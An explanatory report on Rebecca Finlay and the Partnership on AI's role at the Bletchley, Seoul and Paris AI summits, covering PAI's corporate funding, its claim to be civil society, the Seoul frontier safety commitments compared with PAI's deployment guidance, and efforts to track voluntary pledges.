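# Rebecca Finlay and the Partnership on AI at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

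## Finlay, the Partnership on AI and their place at the three summits

Rebecca Finlay is the chief executive of the Partnership on AI (PAI), an American non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities, media organisations and campaign groups. Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments held three summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Finlay chaired a discussion at Bletchley and sat on the Steering Committee of the Paris summit. At Bletchley, the British hosts grouped PAI with academia and civil society (organisations that are neither government nor business). That label is open to dispute, because large technology companies helped to set up PAI and still help to pay for it.

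### PAI, its money and its chief executive

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched PAI in September 2016, and Apple and the Chinese company Baidu joined later, according to the notes to *How to make AI safe*, a London Futurists podcast interview with Finlay. The podcast's hosts describe PAI as a place for the technology giants to meet academics, the media and pressure groups. PAI's web page on how it runs itself, *Transparency and Governance*, instead describes the founders as a coalition of companies, civil-society organisations and academic institutions. It lists the initial funders as Apple, Amazon, Meta (formerly Facebook), Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, all of which gave grants over several years.

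PAI mostly produces guidance. Its staff bring members together and publish recommendations on matters such as how to label AI-generated media and how to treat the workers who prepare data for AI systems. Organisations that sign up to its framework on AI-generated media must write a case study of how they have applied it, and PAI published 16 of these in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

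PAI calls its members partners. Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists 119 partners in 17 countries for 2023: 74 from civil society, 26 from academia and 19 from industry. Finlay later put the total at 140, including 25 based in the EU and UK, when PAI named the first members of a European committee. The board must approve every new partner, and for-profit partners then donate every year.

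Companies supplied 80 per cent of PAI's funds in 2024, foundations 14 per cent and other sources 6 per cent. PAI's tax return for that year, in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, lists revenue of $9.02 million, so the corporate share came to roughly $7.2 million. PAI printed the same percentages for its spending, so one of the two sets may be a mistake. Rent and investment income made up about 6.5 per cent of revenue on the tax return, which fits the "other" share of funding. In 2025, 53 per cent of funding was corporate and 47 per cent philanthropic, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The percentages alone don't show whether companies gave less that year or foundations gave more.

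Finlay is a Canadian who started in banking and then led marketing and policy groups at Canadian health and research organisations. At the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, she founded a programme on AI and society and led government relations. She joined PAI's board in early 2020. When executive director Terah Lyons left a year later, Finlay took over in an acting role, as Lyons and Horvitz announced in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*. PAI named her chief executive in October 2021, after an international search. Her background is more in science policy and government relations than in AI research or campaigning.

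### The summit series

The British government began the series with a fairly narrow subject, the safety of frontier AI. "Frontier AI" is the summits' term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Participants at Bletchley wanted a follow-up every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Seoul summit took place on schedule, but the Paris summit was late.

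| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 |
| Host | United Kingdom | South Korea and United Kingdom | France |
| Format | Closed roundtables on day one; talks between government and company leaders on day two | Leaders' session by video on day one; ministers in person on day two | Two-day gathering, with a week of side events |
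| Main document | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU) | Seoul Declaration | Paris Statement |
| PAI's recorded part | Finlay chaired a roundtable | None | Finlay on the Steering Committee; PAI held its own event |

The series continued with a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. PAI invited its partners to a breakfast there after the summit to discuss the results, as it announced in *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

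### PAI's place at each meeting

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees for Bletchley, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes PAI as one of 46 names under "Academia and civil society". Another 40 entries are mostly companies. Ministers and officials from Canada, Singapore and the UK chaired four of the first day's eight roundtables, and people from PAI's category chaired the other four: Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Finlay. No company executive chaired a roundtable. According to the UK government's summary of the sessions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Finlay's group discussed what national policymakers should do about AI and concluded, among other things, that regulation and innovation must go hand in hand. The sessions were closed, but the chairs reported back in a livestream, according to Computer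 Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*.

The parties to the second day's statement on testing new models, the UK government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes* (2023), were the leaders of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, with no civil-society organisation among them. Finlay therefore had a prominent place in the discussion of what governments should do, but PAI had no recorded part in what governments and companies told each other about testing.

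PAI also held its first Policy Forum in October 2023 as part of the AI Fringe, a programme of events that 25 organisations ran around the summit. In a PAI post afterwards, *UK AI Safety Summit*, Finlay said she was honoured that PAI had been part of the "civil society contingent" and that such gatherings always remind her of who is not in the room.

Seoul was a much smaller meeting, especially for academia and civil society. The official participants list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), last updated on 13 June 2024, has nine organisations in that category, down from 46 at Bletchley, while company entries fell from 40 to 18. PAI is not on the list, but several of its 2024 partners are: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Carnegie Endowment. CSIS wrote that Seoul followed the same invitation list as Bletchley. If that is right, PAI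 may have been invited, but this is a guess.

South Korea's foreign ministry ran a second event, the AI Global Forum, beside the summit on 22 May. In *Opening Remarks*, Foreign Minister Cho (2024) called it a "multi-stakeholder platform", meaning one where companies, governments, academics and civil society all take part. That format would have suited PAI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite*, the speakers at the first expert session came from the Korean and Polish governments, a Korean university, a software trade association, Amazon Web Services and the Korean internet company Naver. PAI's annual report for 2024 does not mention Seoul, whereas its report for 2023 includes Bletchley in its calendar. No known public record places Finlay or PAI at the summit or the forum, though PAI staff could have gone to a side event without appearing on a participants list.

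PAI returned for the Paris summit, this time with a role before it began. Finlay sat on the Steering Committee under the French envoy, Anne Bouverot, and PAI held an event in the city days before the summit, as she recounted in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*. Governments, including Australia's, also had seats on the committee, according to the Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, so Finlay's membership doesn't show how the French hosts classified PAI. The Paris summit was also much larger. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British technology trade body techUK, reports nearly a hundred countries and over a thousand stakeholders. The final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), refers to participants from over 100 countries, and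 Finlay counted "80-plus governments".

### Is PAI civil society?

In its calendar for 2023, Partnership on AI (PAI) wrote that Finlay attended Bletchley "to represent civil society". Yet PAI usually describes itself as a community of academic, civil-society and industry organisations. Most of its partners count as civil society in the strict sense, but PAI itself is a hybrid.

The heading on the British list is weak evidence either way, because the hosts used it loosely. It also covered the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds research, and Cohere for AI, the research lab of an AI company. The Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi was listed under academia and civil society at Bletchley but among the companies at Seoul. The hosts did make one relevant distinction by listing the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, with the companies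 and PAI under academia and civil society.

There is a reasonable case for classing PAI as civil society. It is a charity under American law, and by its own count 100 of its 119 partners in 2023 were from outside industry. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and non-profit organisations. PAI treats its main corporate donations as general support that the donor cannot tie to a project, and its directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what its research finds. Other institutions accept the description. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs an expert network on AI, lists Finlay's stakeholder type as "Civil society" on its profile page, *Rebecca Finlay*. In May 2026 Humanity AI, a group of American foundations, gave PAI $500,000 in a round of grants that Partnership on AI (2026) described as going to civil-society organisations.

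PAI's count of 74 civil-society partners in 2023 is open to question because it included OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had a non-profit parent at the time, so the classification was technically defensible, but the British government grouped it with the companies at Bletchley, as most people would expect. The balance of PAI's board also depends on how OpenAI is classified. Of the 14 directors whom PAI thanked in its report for 2023, seven came from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, and one of the other seven came from OpenAI. If OpenAI is counted as a company, company directors outnumbered the rest eight to six.

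The rule on donations is also limited because a company that cannot steer a project can still stop giving, which would have hurt PAI in 2024. The donors were also involved in the summits. Seven of the ten companies in the Bletchley testing statement were PAI partners that year: Amazon, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. (Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were not.) Finlay was thus representing civil society at a meeting about her own members' products. The London Futurists hosts, who interviewed her in the run-up to Bletchley, presented her differently, in an episode whose full title is about how to make AI safe "according to the tech giants".

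None of this proves that companies distorted PAI's work. More direct evidence comes from a former member, Access Now, an international digital rights group that joined around 2019. It was wary of voluntary ethics from the start. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and need binding safeguards behind them. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year.

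In its resignation letter, Access Now said that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". It had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted red lines, including a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, but the members' views were too far apart for PAI to produce any. The first complaint is that PAI failed at its job of influencing companies, while the second is closer to a description of the limits of consensus among members who include both the sellers of a technology and people who want to ban it. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), also a member, was campaigning against it.

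Lyons, who still ran PAI then, answered in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She said that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI's programmes had been running for only two years. She pointed to incremental choices by corporate members, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a challenge to detect deepfakes. She also said that PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said that PAI decides case by case where it can be of most use. PAI had taken a firm line elsewhere, opposing the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment. But outsiders cannot check whether PAI influenced companies that Lyons would not name, and she was in effect asking for patience on the charge that PAI had not changed its corporate members' behaviour.

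Finlay was on the board during this episode and became acting head less than four months later. VentureBeat also listed Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020. None of the three appears in PAI's partner lists for 2023, 2024 or 2025, and PAI did not explain their absence in its annual reports for those years. The ACLU stayed, and Esha Bhandari of its project on speech, privacy and technology joined PAI's board in 2024.

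## What safety should cover: Finlay's position at Bletchley

Much of the argument about the Bletchley summit concerned what "safety" should cover. The British hosts used the word mainly to mean the dangers of frontier AI. Many campaigners wanted governments to deal first with systems that already help decide who gets a job or a benefit payment. Finlay declined to choose between the two, and also rejected the idea that governments must choose between regulation and innovation.

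### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) recognised both kinds of risk but treated them differently. It noted that organisations already use AI in housing, employment, health and justice, where it poses significant risks. It called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy critically important, but mostly welcomed other international bodies' work on them.

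The governments were more specific about frontier AI, which they thought could cause harm mainly through deliberate misuse or by acting against its developers' intentions. They worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said companies that build the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" to test them.

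The Declaration set an agenda only for frontier risks. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and each country would develop its own policies, including more openness from developers and better tools for testing. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The Declaration does not require any government to pass a law.

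The legal philosopher John Tasioulas said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that governments had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that the summit defined safety too narrowly, around existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both have a point, because the Declaration lists a broad range of concerns but sets out a narrow programme of work.

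### Finlay's reaction

Partnership on AI published Finlay's response on 3 November, the day after the summit. She described Bletchley as the climax of a busy ten days in which President Biden issued an executive order on AI and the G7 countries announced a code of conduct for developers. She singled out the research network from the Declaration.

She also noted two results from the second day: a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the creation of national AI safety institutes, notably in the UK and the US. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that he had taken the idea for the report from the UN's climate panel. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British institute would examine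 risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. This range is closer to Finlay's broad idea of safety than the Declaration's agenda is.

Finlay spoke most warmly about who attended, and was impressed to see governments "who are not often around the usual AI tables". She did not name any, but Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines were all there. She was also pleased that countries had committed to working through the G7 and the OECD and had begun to align voluntary commitments across borders.

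Finlay thought follow-through was still missing. She said she would work to see that governments and companies carried out their commitments with "substantive multistakeholder dialogue, oversight and rigor". Partnership on AI quoted no criticism of the agenda from her, and she did not ask for any particular law.

### The six points of Roundtable 6

Finlay wrote that she "set out 6 critical takeaways" from her roundtable on national policy. The UK government's summary of that session has six points. They are probably the same six, though this is an inference. The hosts discussed the summaries with the chairs but published them as a record of the discussion, so the list is not Finlay's personal manifesto. In short:

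1. Governments everywhere have an interest in getting the full benefits of AI and in managing its risks properly.
2. They should address existing as well as emerging risks, including misuse, loss of control and wider harms to society, with measures in proportion to the risk.
3. AI develops so fast that the balance is hard to strike. Regulation and innovation must go hand in hand, and regulation can drive innovation, for example through product safety laws and sandboxes (schemes in which a regulator lets companies try out products under supervision).
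4. Governments need to understand frontier models, and the uses of AI in different fields, better than they do. Safety institutes may help, but governments still have to work out what these will do.
5. AI crosses borders, so governments should build up their expertise together and share resources and standards. This would help interoperability, the fit between different countries' rules.
6. Governance needs to be quick and flexible. Governments should also narrow the digital divide, through education and skills, to keep the public's trust.

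Most of the six points are hard to disagree with. The hosts had asked the group to discuss monitoring, accountability, licensing and open-source models, but the points contain no position on whether to license developers or restrict open models. Other groups went further. The group led by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and no substitute for regulation. Another raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. Because the sessions were closed, outsiders can't tell whether Finlay's group disagreed about licensing or didn't discuss it.

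The second and third points matter most for Finlay's position. In her post she said her group had seen the need to "work against making binary choices" between regulation and innovation, and between current and future harms. She had made similar arguments before the summit.

### Regulation and innovation

In Partnership on AI's *UNGA 78*, a post for the UN General Assembly in September 2023, Finlay denied that governments had to choose between innovation and speed on one side and responsibility and safety on the other. She didn't set the argument out formally, but together with the roundtable's third point it goes roughly like this:

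- The reason to want innovation is that it benefits people and society.
- People will get those benefits only if someone manages the risks, partly because they won't accept a technology they don't trust. (AI "will only go as far as trust takes it", as Finlay put it later in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*.)
- Some rules manage risks and still leave companies free to develop new products.
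- So a government that regulates well does not have to give up innovation.

The argument is weakest at the word "well". A bad rule can keep a useful product off the market, so the argument depends on lawmakers knowing enough to write a good one. A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because he had a presumption in favour of encouraging innovation and did not see how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand".

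Finlay's argument answers the first reason but not the second, because someone can believe that good regulation helps innovation and still think it is too early to write any. Her own roundtable's call for a deeper understanding of AI gives Sunak some support.

Mittelstadt answered more directly in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), calling Sunak's view "overly bleak" and pointing to years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. This is convincing for software that screens job applicants or scores loans, but less so for frontier models, whose capabilities nobody fully understood, by the governments' own account in the Declaration. For those models, a law could instead require developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it, an idea that came up at the summit, according to the UK Government's account.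 Lawmakers could write such a law without knowing how the model works inside, but they would need a reliable test, and the institutes that might design one were new.

Ana Valdivia, another University of Oxford commentator, cited Roundtable 6 to argue against Sunak and urged Britain to start legislating. But the roundtable's summary doesn't specify a law or a date, so Sunak could have accepted all six of its points and still waited to legislate.

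Sunak had said that companies should not mark their own homework, and he wanted governments to do the testing with the companies' agreement. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, used the same comparison for the safety policies that companies presented at Bletchley, which she said "sound very nice" but were not good enough. She told Computer Weekly that the day had convinced her of the need to regulate "as fast as we can", and that she wanted more voluntary commitments in the meantime, but not as "the endgame". She also saw a tension between the companies' request for more time to test their models before regulation and their argument for releasing those models because only ordinary users could test them properly.

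Finlay's position on this is less clear. She wrote that governments have many levers, "including laws", but did not say when a promise should become a legal duty. PAI had a stake in the answer because it had released its own voluntary guidance for developers on 24 October (Partnership on AI, 2023). The London Futurists hosts guessed that she hoped the summit would make this guidance the basis for "global self-regulation", but she did not ask for that in her post.

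Some British civil-society groups started from Finlay's premise but reached a firmer conclusion. In the AI Fringe's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, they called innovation and governance "partners" and said there was strong evidence that voluntary codes of the kind discussed at the summit do not make companies put safety first. They therefore wanted an act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information and enforce their decisions. Rejecting the choice between regulation and innovation left open the main disagreement, which was over how much should be compulsory and how soon.

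### Present and future harms

Finlay's second argument also has to be pieced together. In her September post she referred to a "body of evidence on current risks" and to "emerging scholarship on long-term risks", and wanted governance to catch up with both. She seems to reason that current harms are well documented, that future harms are less certain but serious enough to prepare for, and that many of the same measures (testing, disclosure, outside expertise) help with both. If so, work on one need not take away from work on the other.

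Finlay's argument depends mostly on a claim she left largely unstated, that the same machinery can address different kinds of harm. This is true in some cases. An institute that can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks can probably also test it for bias. But testing frontier models does little for a worker whom a much simpler program has selected for dismissal.

Such workers were central to an open letter to Sunak from more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that the signatories criticised the summit as a closed event, too concerned with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of harm "in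 the here and now" included dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and predictive policing. Access Now, which had left PAI in 2020, signed the letter.

Amnesty International, another signatory, considered one of Sunak's examples of AI's benefits to be a present harm. In the speech where he promised to address AI's dangers, Sunak had also praised its use in "clamping down on benefit fraudsters". In Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact*, Damini Satija replied that research had shown such systems to be discriminatory and often misused.

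Some people inside the summit agreed with the critics outside. On 1 November, a group of civil-society attendees called for regulation of well-established harms in the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington digital rights group. They mentioned software that affects workers' pay, automated decisions about benefits, and biometric systems in migration and schools. They wanted governments to put these first "instead of narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models" (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Post-Summit civil society communique*, 2023). Finlay, who was also part of the civil-society contingent, was asking governments not to choose between the two.

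The two positions are closer than they look, since both connect present harms to future risks. The letter's signatories wanted to start with present harms, but they thought that tackling these would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Finlay's argument works best against people who would ignore one kind of harm altogether, and hardly anyone at Bletchley proposed that. Sunak wanted his institute to study bias, and the hosts recorded the view that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing ones.

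The critics had good evidence on the harder question of how to divide money, time and ministers' attention. Three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, and only one dealt with effects on society. That group, led by Marietje Schaake, concluded that the risks to democracy, human rights and equality were themselves "an existential threat".

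The hosts had a decent defence, since a summit can specialise and governments were working on other harms elsewhere, for instance in the Council of Europe's negotiations on a treaty covering AI and human rights. But that defence depends on governments acting elsewhere, and Sunak had just said he was in no hurry to legislate in Britain.

### Civil society, the AI Fringe and who was missing

In her post after the summit, Finlay called the inclusion of civil society "the smart thing to do". She explained in her September post that rules for AI need lasting support from everyone they affect, and that people give that support when they are confident that the rule-makers have made real use of their views and expertise. She also wrote that the problems cross borders and disciplines, so no one group knows enough to solve them.

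This argument is more practical than moral, and it sets a high standard. If people's support depends on having some influence, inviting them is not enough. The second day's testing agreement fell short of that standard because it included no civil-society party.

Finlay's remark about who was not in the room was milder than what others said. She did not say whom she meant, and she also praised the British government's hard work. In October, Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* had referred only to "civil society organizations and governments" outside the conversation. Kate Bell of the TUC said plainly that the hosts had denied unions proper representation. Van Huffelen wanted unions, workers, "ordinary people" and more voices from the Global South at future summits.

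Finlay gave the AI Fringe as an example of something better. It ran from 30 October to 3 November in London and elsewhere in Britain, was open to the public, and covered much more than frontier AI. PAI joined early as a core partner and in October described itself as the only one based outside the UK. Industry was also involved, with DeepMind, Accenture and Barclays among the partners.

On 2 November, while leaders were meeting at Bletchley, Finlay was due to speak at Queen Mary University of London. The AI Standards Hub's *AI at a turning point* (2023) lists her on a panel about standards and testing for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The other speakers came from ANEC, which represents European consumers in standard-setting, from the European standards bodies and from Digital Futures Lab, a research group.

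As an experiment in public participation, the Fringe also had 11 members of the public attend sessions, question experts and try out AI tools over four days. They made seven recommendations, among them a global governing body with citizens on it and a kind of flight recorder for AI models, which developers would open when something went wrong. They also wanted laws with penalties. According to the AI Fringe paper, people who had known little about AI on the Monday could add something useful by the Friday. That supports Finlay's claim about knowledge, but it doesn't show that anyone at Bletchley listened to them. The paper's foreword notes that some themes from the Fringe, such as bias and skills, later appeared in British government policy, though ministers may well have got them elsewhere.

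### The $200 million pledge

During the summit week, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that ten American foundations were putting $200 million towards AI in the public interest. Finlay called this "crucial" to ensuring that the summit's commitments were kept. She wrote that civil-society organisations could use the money to make sure that governments supported open science and research on AI's social effects, and that companies met their obligations on safe releases and outside oversight.

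The foundations' priorities were closer to the campaigners' concerns than to the Declaration's agenda. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* lists protecting democracy and rights and empowering workers among them. It is unclear how much of the money was new. The Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says the ten foundations "collectively have $200 million invested", which suggests that the total included earlier grants. PAI takes foundation money itself, so it also stood to gain from an increase in funding.

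At Bletchley, companies agreed to let government institutes test their models before release. Charities had no such agreement, so even one with a grant large enough to hire researchers would still have to ask companies for access.

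## What company promises are worth: the Seoul commitments and PAI's own guidance

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about severe risks from their most capable models. By then PAI had published a much longer list of recommendations for developers. The measures in the two documents are rather different, and neither document is legally binding.

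### The Seoul commitments

The 16 included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. Each promised to publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, by the time of the Paris summit. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an online copy of the document, has three "outcomes":

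1. Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one.
2. Companies are accountable for doing this. They assign roles and resources, and keep reviewing their internal rules.
3. Companies are open about it. They publish how they are carrying out the first two outcomes, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They share further details with trusted bodies, such as their home governments.

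The strongest promise under the first outcome is that, "in the extreme", a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, welcomed this as agreement to set out "red lines".

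How much the promise restrains a company depends on where that company sets its threshold. Suppose one developer's threshold is a model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon, and another's is a model that helps experts invent a new one. If both built the same model, the first might have to stop while the second could continue, and both would have kept their promise. The text limits this freedom a little by requiring companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and take advice from trusted outsiders. But companies still judge for themselves whether their safeguards work, and they can change their approach if they publish the reasons.

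The clause on outside involvement is weaker still. Companies must explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by writing that none of them do.

Several people who praised the commitments in the British announcement still wanted laws. Yoshua Bengio, who was leading the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, said that the promises "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, which signed the commitments, saw them as a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, argued more modestly that they would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

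The list of signatories has grown slowly. The British government added organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, counted 20 signatories in April 2025, including the chip-maker NVIDIA.

### What PAI said about them

Neither Finlay nor PAI appears to have commented on the commitments at the time. PAI's timeline of its first ten years, *Progress Through Partnership*, includes Bletchley and Paris but not Seoul.

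PAI did discuss the commitments four months later, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a report by Howell and Ifayemi (2024) that compared what eight policy frameworks require developers to document. They found that the Seoul text contains several promises of transparency but no detailed guidance on what companies should publish or in what form. They found much the same gap in the G7 code of conduct, which calls for "meaningful information" without defining it.

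This criticism of paperwork matters because outsiders can check a promise only against something written down. If every company reports in its own way, auditors and researchers will also struggle to compare models. Howell and Ifayemi wanted governments to continue the summits, but "with more specificity and tracking of progress on commitments".

### PAI's guidance for developers

PAI released its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment on 24 October 2023, eight days before Bletchley. The guidance came out of a year of meetings between companies, academics, civil-society groups and think tanks. PAI named 11 organisations whose experts it had consulted since April 2023. Seven were AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and all seven later came under the Seoul commitments.

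Developers therefore helped write a standard for their own conduct. That probably makes the guidance more practical, but also less likely to include demands they would refuse. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on PAI's committee on safety-critical AI, called the guidance a critical contribution and said in the same statement that updated regulation was urgently needed to address the documented harms of automated systems.

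*PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* works like a short online questionnaire. A developer first chooses one of three types of model: specialised, such as a music generator; advanced, such as a chatbot; or frontier. If a model falls between two types, the developer should pick the more capable one.

The developer then chooses one of four types of release. In an open release, anyone can get the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In a restricted release, people can use the model only through a service the provider controls. The other two are closed development inside a company and release for research.

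The website then shows the guidelines for that combination. Most have "baseline" practices, which are the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices, which go further. For an openly released music generator, PAI merely recommends that the developer consider light monitoring of user feedback. For a frontier model under restricted release, the baseline includes continuous monitoring and a procedure for restricting or retiring the model if something goes wrong.

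PAI took public comments on its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* until 15 January 2024. According to the guidance, many of the practices were written for companies that train models, and commenters wanted PAI to look at everyone else involved. PAI then extended the guidance to firms that adapt models, host them or build applications on them.

PAI concentrated on open models, which are harder to control because a developer cannot in practice withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. With the software platform GitHub, it brought together more than 50 experts to discuss safeguards for them, and in July it published a report on reducing their risks. Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page shows that in November PAI turned to what the EU could learn from the guidance. The EU was then drafting a code of practice under its AI Act, so parts of the voluntary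 guidance might be incorporated into regulation.

### The two texts compared

PAI's checklist for a frontier model under restricted release has 22 guidelines. The table compares them with the three Seoul outcomes. The comparison is a separate interpretation of the two texts, not one made by PAI or the summit hosts.

| | Seoul commitments | PAI checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (outcome 1) | Assess risks throughout a model's life; consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Give outside testers enough access, computing power and time before release |
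| Limits (outcome 1) | Set thresholds for intolerable risk; halt development or release if safeguards cannot keep risks below them | Define when not to release a model and when to restrict, suspend or retire one |
| Accountability (outcome 2) | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Set up oversight of risks, for example through safety boards and ethics reviews |
| Openness (outcome 3) | Publish how the company is keeping its commitments, except where this creates risk or reveals commercial secrets | Publish test methods, results and limitations, and a list of the model's "key ingredients", such as computing power and approach to training data |
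| Effects on society | A general promise to prioritise research on societal risks | Pay data workers above a local living wage; assess effects on human rights; report environmental costs and severe risks to jobs |

A company about to sell access to a new model might find in testing that the model can help with serious cyberattacks. Under the Seoul commitments, the company compares the result with its own threshold and must cancel the release if no safeguard can bring the risk below that threshold. Under PAI's checklist, the company changes its release plans to deal with the risk, publishes what the tests showed and watches for misuse afterwards. It should also have rules on when not to release a model, but PAI does not ask it to set and publish a threshold for this kind of danger.

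Now suppose the same company pays the people who label its training data less than a living wage. This would fall short of PAI's minimum but would not violate the Seoul commitments.

The Seoul commitments are stricter about extreme dangers, while PAI's checklist covers more kinds of harm and requires more evidence. That breadth fits Finlay's refusal at Bletchley to choose between present and future harms. The two texts would work better together, because outsiders can hardly tell whether a model has crossed a threshold without seeing test results, and publishing those results does not by itself oblige a company to stop.

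The Seoul text has one practical advantage because it names the companies and gives them a deadline. PAI's checklist does neither, so it is hard to accuse a particular company of breaking it. PAI had been firmer with supporters of its framework on AI-generated media, who had to write up how they applied it.

### Who keeps track

Unchecked promises already looked weak before the Seoul summit began. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had promised pre-release access at Bletchley had not yet given it to the British safety institute, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department did not answer the question, replying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

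After Bletchley, Finlay said she would work for oversight of what governments and companies had promised. More than two years later, the declaration from the February 2026 New Delhi summit still set up no way to track voluntary commitments, according to CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*.

In *Building Momentum*, published the week after the Delhi summit, PAI said it would itself track progress on past and future summit commitments. It wanted to be able to state what had come out of "London, Seoul, Paris, and Delhi" and how far anyone had carried it out.

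The tracker, called the Global AI Progress Hub, is not yet open to the public as of December 2026. Partnership on AI (2026) announced it on 6 July, during a United Nations meeting on AI governance, and plans to open it in spring 2027. PAI said the hub would "begin to track" actions from the summits, but it is starting with its own partners. Neither of the two early contributors it named is a frontier developer. One is BBC StoryWorks, which makes branded films, and the other is a series on AI run by the think tank New America.

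Finlay said at the announcement that the field had plenty of principles: "What it lacks is proof". The hub may struggle to supply it, because organisations will describe their own actions and a company that has broken a promise has little reason to say so. PAI's answer is a separate annual report that will assess whether the recorded actions produce results, with a working group that includes people from outside its network. The report's value will depend largely on whether that group looks beyond what companies submit. PAI's partners are also helping to pay for the project, which again raises the question of its independence.

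*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, had already cited a "Seoul Commitment Tracker", so PAI was not the first to have the idea.

### What companies have disclosed

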